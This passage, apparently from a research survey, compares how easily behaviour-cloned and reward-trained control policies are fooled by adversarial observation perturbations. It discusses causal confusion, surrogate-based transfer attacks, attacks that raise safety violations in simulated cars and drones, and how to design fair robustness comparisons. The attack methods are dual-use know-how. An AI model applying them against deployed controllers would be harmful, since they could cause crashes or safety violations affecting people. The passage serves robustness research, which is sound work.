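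An imperfect reward could do worse. Suppose that the inferred reward differs from the true one by at most $\beta$ in any transition. The optimal Q-values then differ by at most $\beta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \beta/(1-\gamma)$, and the margin between two actions can change by up to

$$\frac{2\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\beta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.2 points in Pong. An error of this size could leave the policy's preferred action unchanged on clean frames but reduce its margin almost to nothing, so the damage wouldn't show in clean performance. Errors can also widen margins, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

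Errors in an inferred reward affect the choice of action only if they favour one action over another. If the inferred reward differs from the true one by a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, every Q-value in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, and the margins between actions do not change. The ambiguity of IRL therefore does not by itself make a policy easier to attack.

IQ-Learn fits a Q-function directly instead of learning a reward first. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function and vice versa. An error in IQ-Learn's reward is therefore also an error in its Q-function, not a separate source of weakness. Garg and colleagues also describe a version that restricts the reward to smooth functions, but this does not guarantee a smooth policy, because the best action can still switch abruptly where the values of two actions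 cross.

Mohan and colleagues suggest that GAIL's adversarial objective may also change a policy's stability and its sensitivity to perturbations, particularly when GAIL trains on recordings alone. For example, the discriminator could pick up an irrelevant visual difference between the expert's frames and the learner's, and so reward the policy for responding to it. Their experiment is a weak test of this suggestion because the GAIL-style policy and the clone had nearly the same training. Errors in the reward could explain the lower robustness that Korkmaz claims for IRL policies on Atari, but her abstracts do not separate those errors from other possible causes.

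### Clones that copy the wrong cause

A clone can also predict the expert's actions correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can achieve a low training loss by braking only when the indicator is on. On the road, the indicator stays off until the car brakes, so a clone that learns this rule doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better because it has to use the pedestrian as its cue to brake.

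De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. On Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they printed it on the screen as a small number. Clones given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as clones without it, or never did. On Pong, the clone given the number predicted held-out expert moves better than the clone without it but scored fewer points.

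An earlier experiment in the game GTA V compared a driving network that received the car's recent positions with one that did not. The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, it covered about half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the results varied widely.

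Recent observations often reveal the previous action, and experts tend to repeat their actions, so a policy trained to imitate them can learn to copy the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. Policies that take the usual stack of four Atari frames may have this problem too.

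Training on reward should discourage this error, because a car that waits for its own brake light crashes during training, which lowers its return. In one of their remedies, de Haan and colleagues train a network that can represent a policy for every possible subset of causes, run some of these policies in the environment, and use the returns to identify the right subset. They can also do without reward by asking the expert what it would do in selected states. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither rewards nor further expert advice. The method varies the initial state of the system to find out which features to hide from the clone. The paper applies it to cart-pole and a simulated reaching arm.

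The link to adversarial attacks is less direct than it looks. Suppose that switching on the indicator brightens its pixels by $c$ and moves the clone's margin by $M$. If the network is roughly linear, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the margin through those pixels by only

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{c}\,M.$$

If an indicator goes from black to white, an attacker with a budget of one grey level can produce only 1/255 of its effect, which is unlikely to change the action. An attacker who may repaint a few pixels completely could switch the indicator on or off. Causal confusion therefore predicts a weakness to small visible patches more clearly than to faint changes across the whole image. A very faint cue would be an exception, because if it changes its pixels by only two grey levels, a budget of one grey level can produce half of its effect. Such a cue would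 also be a non-robust feature.

Reward-trained policies can also depend on irrelevant parts of the image, as Korkmaz's double DQN did on RoadRunner. Training on reward removes a policy's reliance on a false cue only if that reliance lowers return during training.

In the experiments on causal confusion, the learner's own actions changed the cue, and there was no attacker. It is therefore still a conjecture that causal confusion makes clones easier to attack, but the version of Pong with the printed number would allow a direct test. An attacker could change only the number, for both a clone and a DQN trained on the same images. If the conjecture is right, the clone should lose many more points than the DQN.

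## Whether cloned and reward-trained policies share the same weak points

Suppose a clone is trained on a DQN's recorded play, and a perturbation computed on the clone also makes the DQN lose. The clone never received a reward, so a policy can have this weakness without being trained on reward. At least part of the weakness comes from something the two policies share, such as the task, the observations, the network or the behaviour the clone copied. Copied behaviour complicates the argument, because training on reward may have given the DQN a weakness that the clone learned by copying it.

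Security researchers have run similar experiments using transfer attacks, in which they develop an attack against an imitation of the victim policy and then use it on the victim. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) shows formally that copying a reward-trained policy can be treated as imitation learning. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a variant in which the imitation learns the victim's Q-values.

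Successful transfer shows that weak points overlap, but not that the two policies are equally vulnerable. Let $m$ be the expert's action margin at some observation and $g$ the gradient of that margin, and suppose that both networks are roughly linear nearby. An attacker who has only the clone moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the clone's margin. Let $q$ be the fraction of $\|g\|_1$ that lies on inputs where the two policies' gradients have the same sign. The perturbation lowers the expert's margin by $\varepsilon(2q-1)\|g\|_1$, so for $q$ above one half it overturns the expert's choice when

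$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^*}{2q-1}, \qquad \varepsilon^*=\frac{m}{\|g\|_1},$$

where $\varepsilon^*$ is the budget that would be enough with the expert's own weights. The overlap is $q$ and the expert's vulnerability is $\varepsilon^*$, and either can change without the other. With $q = 0.6$, the transferred attack needs five times the direct budget, whether that budget is 0.001 or 0.01. Even with $q = 1$, the clone could need ten times the expert's budget, or a tenth of it.

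### Perturbations computed on an imitation

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, trained DQN, A2C and PPO policies on cart-pole. (A2C is a close relative of A3C.) They imitated each policy from 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 observations of its behaviour and used FGSM to find perturbations that changed the imitation's action. They then showed the same perturbed inputs to the original policy and counted how often its action changed too. The averages per episode of 500 steps were:

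| Victim | 5,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.11 | 78.19 | 3.30 |
| A2C | 156.44 | 151.47 | 21.58 |
| PPO | 173.94 | 112.96 | 74.71 |

The victim changed its action in at most 35 per cent of steps. This share rose with more observations, which Behzadan and Hsu attribute to a smaller gap between the imitation's training data and the victim's.

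Random noise was not tested, so some of these changes might have happened under any disturbance of similar size. When the pole is nearly upright, pushing left and pushing right are about equally good, so a slight change to the input could switch the policy from one to the other with little effect on performance.

The count also doesn't measure lost return. Behzadan and Hsu do report returns for a second attack, in which victims lost between 478 and 491 points per episode after only 6 to 11 perturbations. However, they assumed that every perturbation forced the action the attacker wanted. The result therefore shows that the imitation's Q-function is good at identifying which mistakes greatly reduce return, but not that perturbations transfer.

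Behzadan and Hsu trained the imitating policy with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, so it wasn't a pure clone either. This method combines a loss for copying the expert with Q-learning on recorded rewards, then lets the learner play on its own.

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) trained their imitations only on the victims' observations and actions, without reward. The victims were DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an extended DQN) policies on cart-pole, and DQN policies on Pong and Space Invaders. The imitations of the DQN policies predicted the next action correctly 93 per cent of the time on cart-pole, 97 per cent on Pong and 86 per cent on Space Invaders.

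On cart-pole, perturbations from the imitations changed the victims' actions more often than Gaussian noise of the same length did. Yet in all three games, they lowered the return barely more than noise did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such experiments should use random noise as the baseline. Their result also makes Behzadan and Hsu's counts harder to interpret, since a perturbation can change many more actions than noise does while lowering the victim's score only slightly more.

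Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks grew weaker as a game went on. They suggest that the attack drives the victim into states missing from the imitation's training data, so the imitation predicts the victim's actions badly. This is the same drift that harms cloned policies, and here it weakens the attack. Weak transfer over a whole game may therefore understate how much the two policies' weak points overlap in ordinary play.

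*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closest to testing whether cloned and reward-trained policies share the same weak points. Inkawhich, Chen and Li attacked DQN and PPO policies on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, using perturbations from either a clone of the victim or a second reward-trained policy with the victim's architecture and algorithm. Small uniform noise alone had badly hurt the first policies they trained, so they trained the victims with such noise. This helps separate the effect of a deliberate pattern from that of noise, but it also means that the victims were not trained in the standard way.

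In all four games, the clone's perturbations did about as much damage as those from the second reward-trained policy. By the formula above, this suggests that the clone's gradients agreed with the victim's about as well as the second policy's did. The clone had a smaller network than the victim, but it had learned from the victim's decisions, while the second policy had learned the game independently.

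Inkawhich and colleagues also computed perturbations on two networks that did not choose actions. One predicted the victim's future return from the current frames, and the other predicted the next frame. Perturbations from both harmed the victims, though usually less than the clone's did. Unlike the clone, the return predictor had learned from rewards, so training on reward was evidently not what gave a network the same weak points as the victim.

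Each score is an average of only ten games. Inkawhich and colleagues transferred attacks only from the clones to the victims. They did not test the clones against perturbations computed on the victims or on the clones themselves.

### Demonstrations and safety violations

In a larger study, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured damage to safety as well as return. They attacked policies trained to maximise reward while keeping a safety cost low. The policies controlled simulated cars and drones in four tasks, and a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The four car and drone policies were all trained with a variant of PPO that penalises safety violations.

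The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour for each victim. From these, Fan and colleagues learned a model of the dynamics and a score that separates the demonstrator's states from a learner's. The learner's policy then served as the surrogate on which they computed perturbations. In the four car and drone tasks, the cost is the number of steps, out of at most 300, in which the victim breaks a rule about position or speed. With a budget of 0.10, the average costs were:

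| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | Transferred from the surrogate | Computed on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

(The transferred figures are averages of 50 episodes and the others of 20.)

The overlap appears to depend heavily on the task. On CarCircle, perturbations computed on the surrogate did almost as much harm as those computed on the victim. On DroneRun, they did only a quarter as much harm, which was less than random noise did. The DroneRun victim clearly had weak points, but the surrogate was of little use for finding them at this budget. Across all five tasks, with three budgets each, the transferred attack beat every random baseline in 12 of 15 cases.

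Return was a poor measure of the damage. On MetaDrive, where the cost counts steps above the speed limit, the largest budget raised the cost from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered the return only from 256.5 to 246.7. On DroneRun, increasing the budget raised both the return, from 829.0 to 963.9, and the cost, from 8.68 to 256.14.

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The transferred attack sent it off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise with the same size limit did so in none of five runs.

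They then replaced the victim's demonstrations with recordings of other, independently trained policies for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies and three budgets, the median ratio of the cost with these recordings to the cost with the victim's own demonstrations was 1.03. The attack thus did not depend on copying the victim's particular behavior, which suggests that policies for the same task share weak points.

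These policies had all learned from reward, however, and so had the surrogate. It trained on the task's reward together with the safety score inferred from the demonstrations, by the same kind of algorithm as the car and drone victims. Despite the title, the study therefore measures transfer from one reward-trained policy to another, and its results cannot stand in for a test with a clone. (Fan and colleagues also tested several defences.)

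### Non-robust features as a property of the data

Research on image classifiers offers an explanation of why separately trained networks should share weak points at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary datasets contain non-robust features. For two classes with labels $y = \pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation:

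$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

If a feature $f$ has a correlation of 0.2 with the label and a permitted perturbation can always shift $f$ by 0.5 against the label, the correlation under perturbation is −0.3. Standard training favors such a feature because it improves accuracy on clean data. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same features, so a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

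To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the wrong classes were chosen at random. It was right 43.7 per cent of the time when each original class always received the same wrong label, although learning from the visible objects would have led it to the wrong class.

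They also trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with one classifier. Perturbations made with that classifier most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. When they removed most non-robust features from the training images, standard training produced a much more robust classifier. The same training method can therefore give fragile or robust networks, depending on the data.

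The hypothesis applies easily to a clone, which is a classifier trained with the expert's actions as labels. A DQN has no labels, but a pattern that predicts which action is valuable would be useful to it in the same way. If the expert plays well, many of the same patterns should help both policies. But a DQN also trains on frames from its own bad play, where a pattern that works on the expert's frames may be useless. Ilyas and colleagues tested only images, and they accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

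### Sensitive directions across Atari games

Korkmaz (2022) examined this hypothesis for Atari in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. She calls a direction in observation space "high-sensitivity" if a small step along it greatly lowers the return, while a step of the same length in a random direction does not.

To find one, she computed a minimal perturbation for a single random frame stack and scaled it to a fixed length. She then added it to every observation in another episode, either of the same game or of a different one. She used the Carlini-Wagner attack and an elastic-net variant that changes fewer pixels. The impacts below, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total loss), are averages over ten episodes:

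| Game attacked | Gaussian noise | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini-Wagner, same game | Carlini-Wagner, other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.118 | 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.019 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.017 |
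| Pong | 0.045 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

A direction found in another game did far more harm than noise in all six games when it came from the elastic-net attack, but in only three when it came from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The correlation across games holds for some directions, but its extent depends on which attack found them.

Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions come from the training environments, not from the algorithm or the architecture. On Pong, she tried four architectures, and directions from one network had an impact of at least 0.966 on all of them. But every policy in the study was a double DQN or a variant of one, and none had learned from demonstrations, so the shared directions could still be a product of Q-learning.

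One result in her paper does apply to cloned policies, because its proof doesn't depend on how the weights were trained. For a policy with linear scores $w_a^\top s$, she shows that if some action $b$ is disastrous in many states, then the weight vector $w_b$ is a high-sensitivity direction. A step along it raises the score of $b$ more than any other action's, whatever the state. When there are many inputs, a random step of the same length is almost at right angles to all the weight vectors, so it changes the scores little. The proof assumes that the weight vectors are of similar length and not too closely aligned.

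### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested transfer in both directions between a clone and its expert with the same architecture. On Atari, this would mean training a DQN, cloning it with an identical network, computing perturbations against each and applying both sets to both policies. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* tested transfer only among five cloning algorithms, and Huang and colleagues tested it only among three kinds of reward-trained policy.

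Both directions matter because attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Suppose the DQN's margin depends equally on 100 pixels, and the clone's depends equally on those 100 and 900 others. An FGSM perturbation computed on the clone changes all the pixels the DQN relies on, so it works at full strength against the DQN. One computed on the DQN changes only a tenth of the pixels the clone relies on.

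*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) found a similar imbalance between reward-trained policies for a simulated hopping robot, though the attacks changed the robot's starting state, not its observations. Of the starting states that made a PPO policy fail, 98 per cent also made an A2C policy fail, but only 13 per cent of those that made the A2C policy fail also made the PPO policy fail.

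The test would also need a second DQN and a second clone, trained from different random starts, to show how well perturbations transfer when the training method stays the same. Suppose perturbations made for the first clone harmed the first DQN as much as those made for the second DQN did, and perturbations made for the first DQN harmed the first clone as much as those made for the second clone did. The training signal would then have little effect on where the weak points lie. A third clone, trained on human play, would show whether the overlap remains when the clone isn't copying a reward-trained policy.

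## What a fair comparison requires

In at least one published experiment, researchers attacked both kinds of policy side by side. CARLA, an open driving simulator, comes with two trained driving agents, one cloned from demonstrations and one trained on reward with A3C. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the simulated road and varied their position, angle and spacing. They recorded whether each car left its lane, left the road or crashed. Some patterns made both agents err, but the cloned agent did better. The extended paper, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), repeats that the attacks succeeded more often against the reward-trained agent.

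This is the opposite of Korkmaz's ranking, though on a different task and with a different kind of attack. The paint changes the road itself, so it isn't an observation perturbation in the strict sense, although it should affect the car only through the camera. A bigger problem is that the two agents differed in much more than their training signal. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, give these details of the two:

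| | Cloned agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routes with one turn, training town | 89% | 34% |
| Success on routes with one turn, new town | 59% | 12% |
| Distance between drifts into the opposite lane, in traffic | 33.4 km | 0.18 km |
| Camera input | One image, 200 × 88 pixels | Last two images, 84 × 84 pixels |
| Driving experience | 14 hours | About 12 days |
| Dropout and altered training images | Yes | No |

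(The drift distances are for the training town and the training weather.)

The difference in clean driving could by itself explain the result. Boloor and colleagues chose scenarios in which the agents committed few infractions without the paint, which reduces the problem. But a car that barely completes a turn can be forced out of its lane by a smaller disturbance than one that completes it easily.

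The cloned agent had also received something close to a defence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on images with added blur, noise, missing pixels and changes of brightness and contrast. While recording the demonstrations, they disturbed the steering at random, with a probability of 0.1 in each second, or about 5,000 times over 14 hours, and recorded how the driver recovered. The agent was therefore trained on many examples of recovery, which cloned agents are usually said to lack.

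The A3C agent is also a poor representative of reward training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues could not search extensively for good training settings. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports that a later PPO agent completed every one-turn route in the training town. Boloor and colleagues' result therefore shows only that one strong clone coped better with painted lines than one weak reward-trained agent.

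### Matching the policies

Two policies with identical layers can face attacks of different strength under the same nominal budget if their inputs are scaled differently. Suppose one takes pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, while the other takes those values after the mean is subtracted and the result is divided by a standard deviation of 0.25. A budget of 0.01 at the network's input allows a change of 2.6 grey levels in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The second policy will probably look more robust because its attacker can change each pixel only a quarter as much. Setting the budget on the camera image, before either policy's preprocessing, avoids this problem. The painted lines met this condition because both cars drove on the same road.

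A difference in clean performance can distort the ranking in either direction. A policy that rarely succeeds, such as implicit BC on the Can task, can appear robust because an attack can barely lower its success rate. A mediocre policy can also appear fragile, because it was already close to failing. One solution is to save copies of both networks throughout training and compare pairs with similar clean returns. An early copy of a DQN may differ from a finished one in other ways, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison at several levels of performance.

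A fair comparison also needs enough demonstrations. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot policy on datasets of a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations. Its performance stopped improving at about 16,000, both in familiar settings and with unfamiliar objects and tables. An experimenter who stopped at a few hundred might mistake the effects of too little data for a weakness of cloning. Robustness to attack might level off at a different number from clean performance, so it helps to plot robustness against dataset size.

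The source of the demonstrations affects a policy's behaviour as well as its skill. A human demonstrator might keep to the middle of the lane, and a car trained to copy that driver would do the same, while a reward-trained car might cut corners to save time. A perturbation that shifts both cars 30 cm to the side may then put only the reward-trained car on the pavement. The cloned car would look more robust because of the driving style it copied, even if its network is just as easy to fool. In CARLA, an automated driver with privileged information about the simulation supplied 80 per cent of the demonstrations and a human supplied the rest.

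Chance differences between training runs can also produce a false ranking. Suppose the two methods are equally robust on average, but the return under attack varies among networks trained by the same method with a standard deviation of 100 points. If the experimenter trains one network by each method, the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 141 points. Assuming normal distributions, a gap of at least 100 points will appear in 48 per cent of such experiments. With six networks for each method, a gap that large between the average returns will appear in 8 per cent. Playing more games with the same two networks measures their returns more precisely but does not show how much other networks trained by the same methods would vary.

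### Attacks that treat both kinds alike

It is better to strengthen the attack on each policy until that policy's return stops falling than to give each attacker the same number of gradient steps. The same number of steps does not ensure equal effort, since the gradients may be more useful against one policy than the other. At the same budget, Chen and colleagues' attacks on Diffusion Policy ranged from harmless to almost always successful.

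Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, followed a similar rule when they compared five reward-trained algorithms on simulated robots. They used 25 steps of PGD because further steps made no significant difference, and they ran every experiment with six random seeds. They did not test cloned policies, but their design would suit a comparison that included them.

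However, their choice of loss would need to change. They followed the gradient of each algorithm's actor loss. For PPO, this loss is based on the probabilities of actions. For soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions, it depends on a critic's estimate of the return an action will bring. The same attack, PGD, can therefore optimize a different objective against each algorithm.

The simplest attack goal that works for every policy is to change the action. The attacker reduces the action margin or, for continuous actions, moves the output as far as possible from its clean value. Both goals require only the policy's outputs, which a clone and a DQN both provide. For discrete actions, the margin is safer than the log-probability of the chosen action. When a clone is almost certain of its choice, the log-probability gradient can be so small that rounding errors corrupt it, which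 makes the clone look robust for a numerical reason.

Such an attack does not account for how much each mistake lowers the return, so experimenters should judge its result by the return rather than by the number of changed actions.

An attacker with a critic can aim at costly mistakes directly. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this one-step attack on a SAC policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot:

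$$x' = x - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\, q(\bar x,\mu(x))}{\|\nabla_x\, q(\bar x,\mu(x))\|_2}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the policy's mean action, $q$ is the critic, $\eta$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and $\bar x$ is a copy of the observation that is held fixed when computing the gradient. Because $\bar x$ is fixed, the perturbation can lower $q$ only by changing the action. Otherwise, the attacker might lower the critic's estimate while the policy continued to act well.

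A cloned policy has no critic to attack, because the cloning loss doesn't involve estimating reward. If an experimenter attacks a SAC policy through its critic and a cloned policy through its action probabilities, only the first attack uses an estimate of which mistakes lose the most reward. The SAC policy may then lose more reward because the attack on it used more information. An inaccurate critic would bias the comparison the other way by misdirecting the attack.

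This attack does not apply equally even among reward-trained policies. PPO and A3C usually train a critic that estimates the value of a state without taking an action as input, so that critic cannot supply $q$. An experimenter could fit a new critic to each finished policy by running the policy and recording the true reward, but the comparison would then depend on each critic's accuracy.

A learned adversary does not need the policy to have a critic. It is trained to minimize expected return, the same objective Schott and colleagues give their attacker. The policy and the original task together form the adversary's environment. The adversary observes the state, chooses a perturbation within the budget and receives $-r_t$ as its reward, so any suitable reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it. The clone was trained without a reward, but the experimenter has one and can use it to train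 adversaries against both policies.

Of these three approaches, only changing the action and learning to minimise return treat a clone and a reward-trained policy alike. But training an adversary can fail. On Atari, the adversary would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. If it learned to beat the DQN but not the clone, the clone would look more robust than it was. A careful experimenter would try several learned adversaries and the action-changing attack on every policy, and keep the lowest return for each policy.

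Restricting the perturbation to a few numbers makes the search easier, but the attack's success still depends on the objective. In their extended paper, Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose where to search next, to place lines that would attack the cloned agent. They compared three objectives, using 600 simulated drives for each. On right turns, 9.5 per cent of drives ended in a collision when they optimised the sum of the steering angles, 24.0 per cent when they maximised the deviation from the clean path, and 95.2 per cent when they maximised the absolute difference from the clean steering angles.

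The sum of steering angles fails partly because movements to the left and right cancel. On a straight road, a car that swerves right and then steers back left can have almost the same total as a car that never swerved, so an optimiser cannot use the sum to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. Boloor and colleagues used this sum to compare the cloned and reward-trained agents. They swept a fixed grid of patterns, which limits the problem, but a stronger search might have changed the gap between the agents.

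A fixed budget can also be too strong in some states and too weak in others. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open ground may lose nearly all the information in its observation and still recover, while the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. Their reward-preserving attacks limit the damage instead of only the size of the perturbation. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving at a state-action pair if

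$$Q^*_\xi(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

$Q^*$ is the best value achievable without an attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable against the strongest permitted attack, and $Q^*_\xi$ is the best achievable against $\xi$. Each value assumes a policy adapted to those conditions. If $Q^*$ is 1,000, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ is 200 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, then $Q^*_\xi$ must be at least 680.

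Schott and colleagues designed these attacks for training, but the idea could also help when comparing policies, since an attack that makes both fail completely doesn't show which is more robust. The exact limit depends on the task and not on the victim. In practice, they estimate it with a learned critic and a reference policy that tracks the policy being trained. A comparison should use one reference policy to set the limits for both victims, because the clone and the reward-trained policy would face different limits if each served as its own reference.

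### Choosing a measure of robustness

Even with a fair attack, the ranking can depend on how the experimenter measures the damage. Consider an invented example in which the same attack reduces a reward-trained policy's return from 1,000 to 400 and a clone's return from 600 to 300:

| Measure | Reward-trained policy | Clone | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 600 | 300 | Clone |
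| Relative loss | 60% | 50% | Clone |
| Return under attack | 400 | 300 | Reward-trained policy |

Relative loss depends on which score counts as zero, so it may not fully correct for the policies' different starting points. Suppose a policy that does nothing useful still receives 250 points for surviving until the end. Measured from that baseline, the reward-trained policy loses 600 of 750 points, or 80 per cent, and the clone loses 300 of 350, or 86 per cent. The clone now has the larger relative loss, although neither policy's behaviour has changed. Korkmaz's impact measure sets the baseline by subtracting the lowest possible score, but other baselines could also be reasonable.

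The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing which of the two policies to deploy should care most about their returns under attack, 400 and 300, provided that return captures everything that matters. It did not for Fan and colleagues' drone, which broke more safety rules under attack while its return rose. Testing whether the training signal causes fragility requires policies with the same clean return. If both start at 1,000, the one with more return under attack also has the smaller absolute and relative loss, whatever the baseline. Matching clean performance therefore makes the measures agree and also removes a source of bias.

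A ranking of policies at one perturbation budget may not hold at another. Schott and colleagues fine-tuned each policy against perturbations of one constant size, and each coped well with that size but less well with much smaller or larger ones. An experimenter could make almost any of these policies look best by testing only one size. Plotting return against budget would show where the ranking changes.

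### Cloning a reward-trained expert

One way to meet most of these conditions is to clone a reward-trained expert and attack both networks. The experimenter trains several experts from different random starts and records their play without an attack. For each expert, a clone with the same architecture and preprocessing learns from the recordings until its clean return matches the expert's. Because the clone also copies the expert's style of play, a difference under attack is unlikely to come from one policy taking more risks than the other.

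The clone still differs from the DQN in both its training signal and the states it sees during training. To separate the two causes, the experimenter could train a second clone on all the frames from the DQN's training, labelled with the actions the finished DQN would choose. This clone would see the same states as the DQN but learn from labels instead of rewards. If the ordinary clone proved fragile and this one did not, the range of training states would be the more likely explanation.

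The clone's training labels should be the expert's chosen actions, not its full set of Q-values or action probabilities. Q-values would also give the clone information the expert learned from reward, such as how much better the chosen action was than the next best. Even with plain action labels, the clone may inherit some weaknesses from the expert's decisions. The experiment would show how cloning changes the robustness of a given behaviour, but the result might not apply to clones of human drivers. Using human demonstrations would test those clones more directly, but would make skill and style much harder to match.

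The experimenter should compare each clone with its own expert and then average the results over experts. Five clones of one DQN all depend on the same expert, so they are not five independent tests. The design therefore needs several experts, which takes a long time where training on reward is slow.

### Fine-tuning two copies of one model

Another design starts with a single model already trained on demonstrations. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy on further demonstrations and another on reward, then attacks both. The copies share an architecture, an image encoder and all their training before fine-tuning. This design suits vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and written instructions and output robot actions, because training one from scratch is expensive.

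Liu, Gao and colleagues used this design without the attack. They started with OpenVLA, an open model with a seven-billion-parameter language component, and trained two copies to pick up an object and place it on a plate or in a container. One copy learned by supervised training on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, which computes the arm's path by geometry. The other trained with PPO after a warm-up on 140 demonstrations. Both copies were trained with the same method, which adjusts a small set of added weights.

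Their perturbations were natural, in the sense that nobody computed them against either policy. They overlaid random textures on the objects or the whole image, introduced unfamiliar objects and instructions, and changed the position of the arm or the object. Some of their results were as follows, with success rates in per cent and losses in percentage points:

| Test | Success: supervised / PPO | Points lost: supervised / PPO | Relative loss: supervised / PPO |
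|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1 / 93.8 | – | – |
| Strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7 / 63.0 | 22.4 / 30.8 | 29% / 33% |
| Strong texture on whole image | 50.5 / 66.7 | 27.6 / 27.1 | 35% / 29% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9 / 79.7 | 44.2 / 14.1 | 57% / 15% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6 / 74.5 | 49.5 / 19.3 | 63% / 21% |

(The losses are calculated here from the success rates.)

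The row for textures on objects and the arm has the same pattern as the invented example. The supervised copy loses less in both absolute and relative terms, but the PPO copy still succeeds more often. Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that the two methods have comparable visual robustness. In the last two rows, PPO is better on every measure.

These results fit the argument about recovery. Moving the object or the arm changes the true state, and a policy that has learned by trial and error has practised recovering from such changes. The PPO copy's advantage is much smaller with the textures, which change only the image, as an observation attack does. Reward fine-tuning might therefore do little to stop an attacker from changing an action but still help the robot recover afterwards. This is a conjecture, because random textures are not chosen to exploit a policy's weak points. The strong textures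 can also change a pixel by up to half its range, which makes them far more visible than the usual attacks.

The copies' clean success rates differ by almost 16 points, so they are not fully matched. A PPO checkpoint from earlier in training, with a success rate near 78 per cent, would be a better match for the supervised copy. Liu, Gao and colleagues average their results over three random seeds. But they describe testing the converged PPO policy and the best supervised one, which suggests that the seeds varied the test episodes and not the training. If so, the small differences under visual changes could be specific to these two networks.

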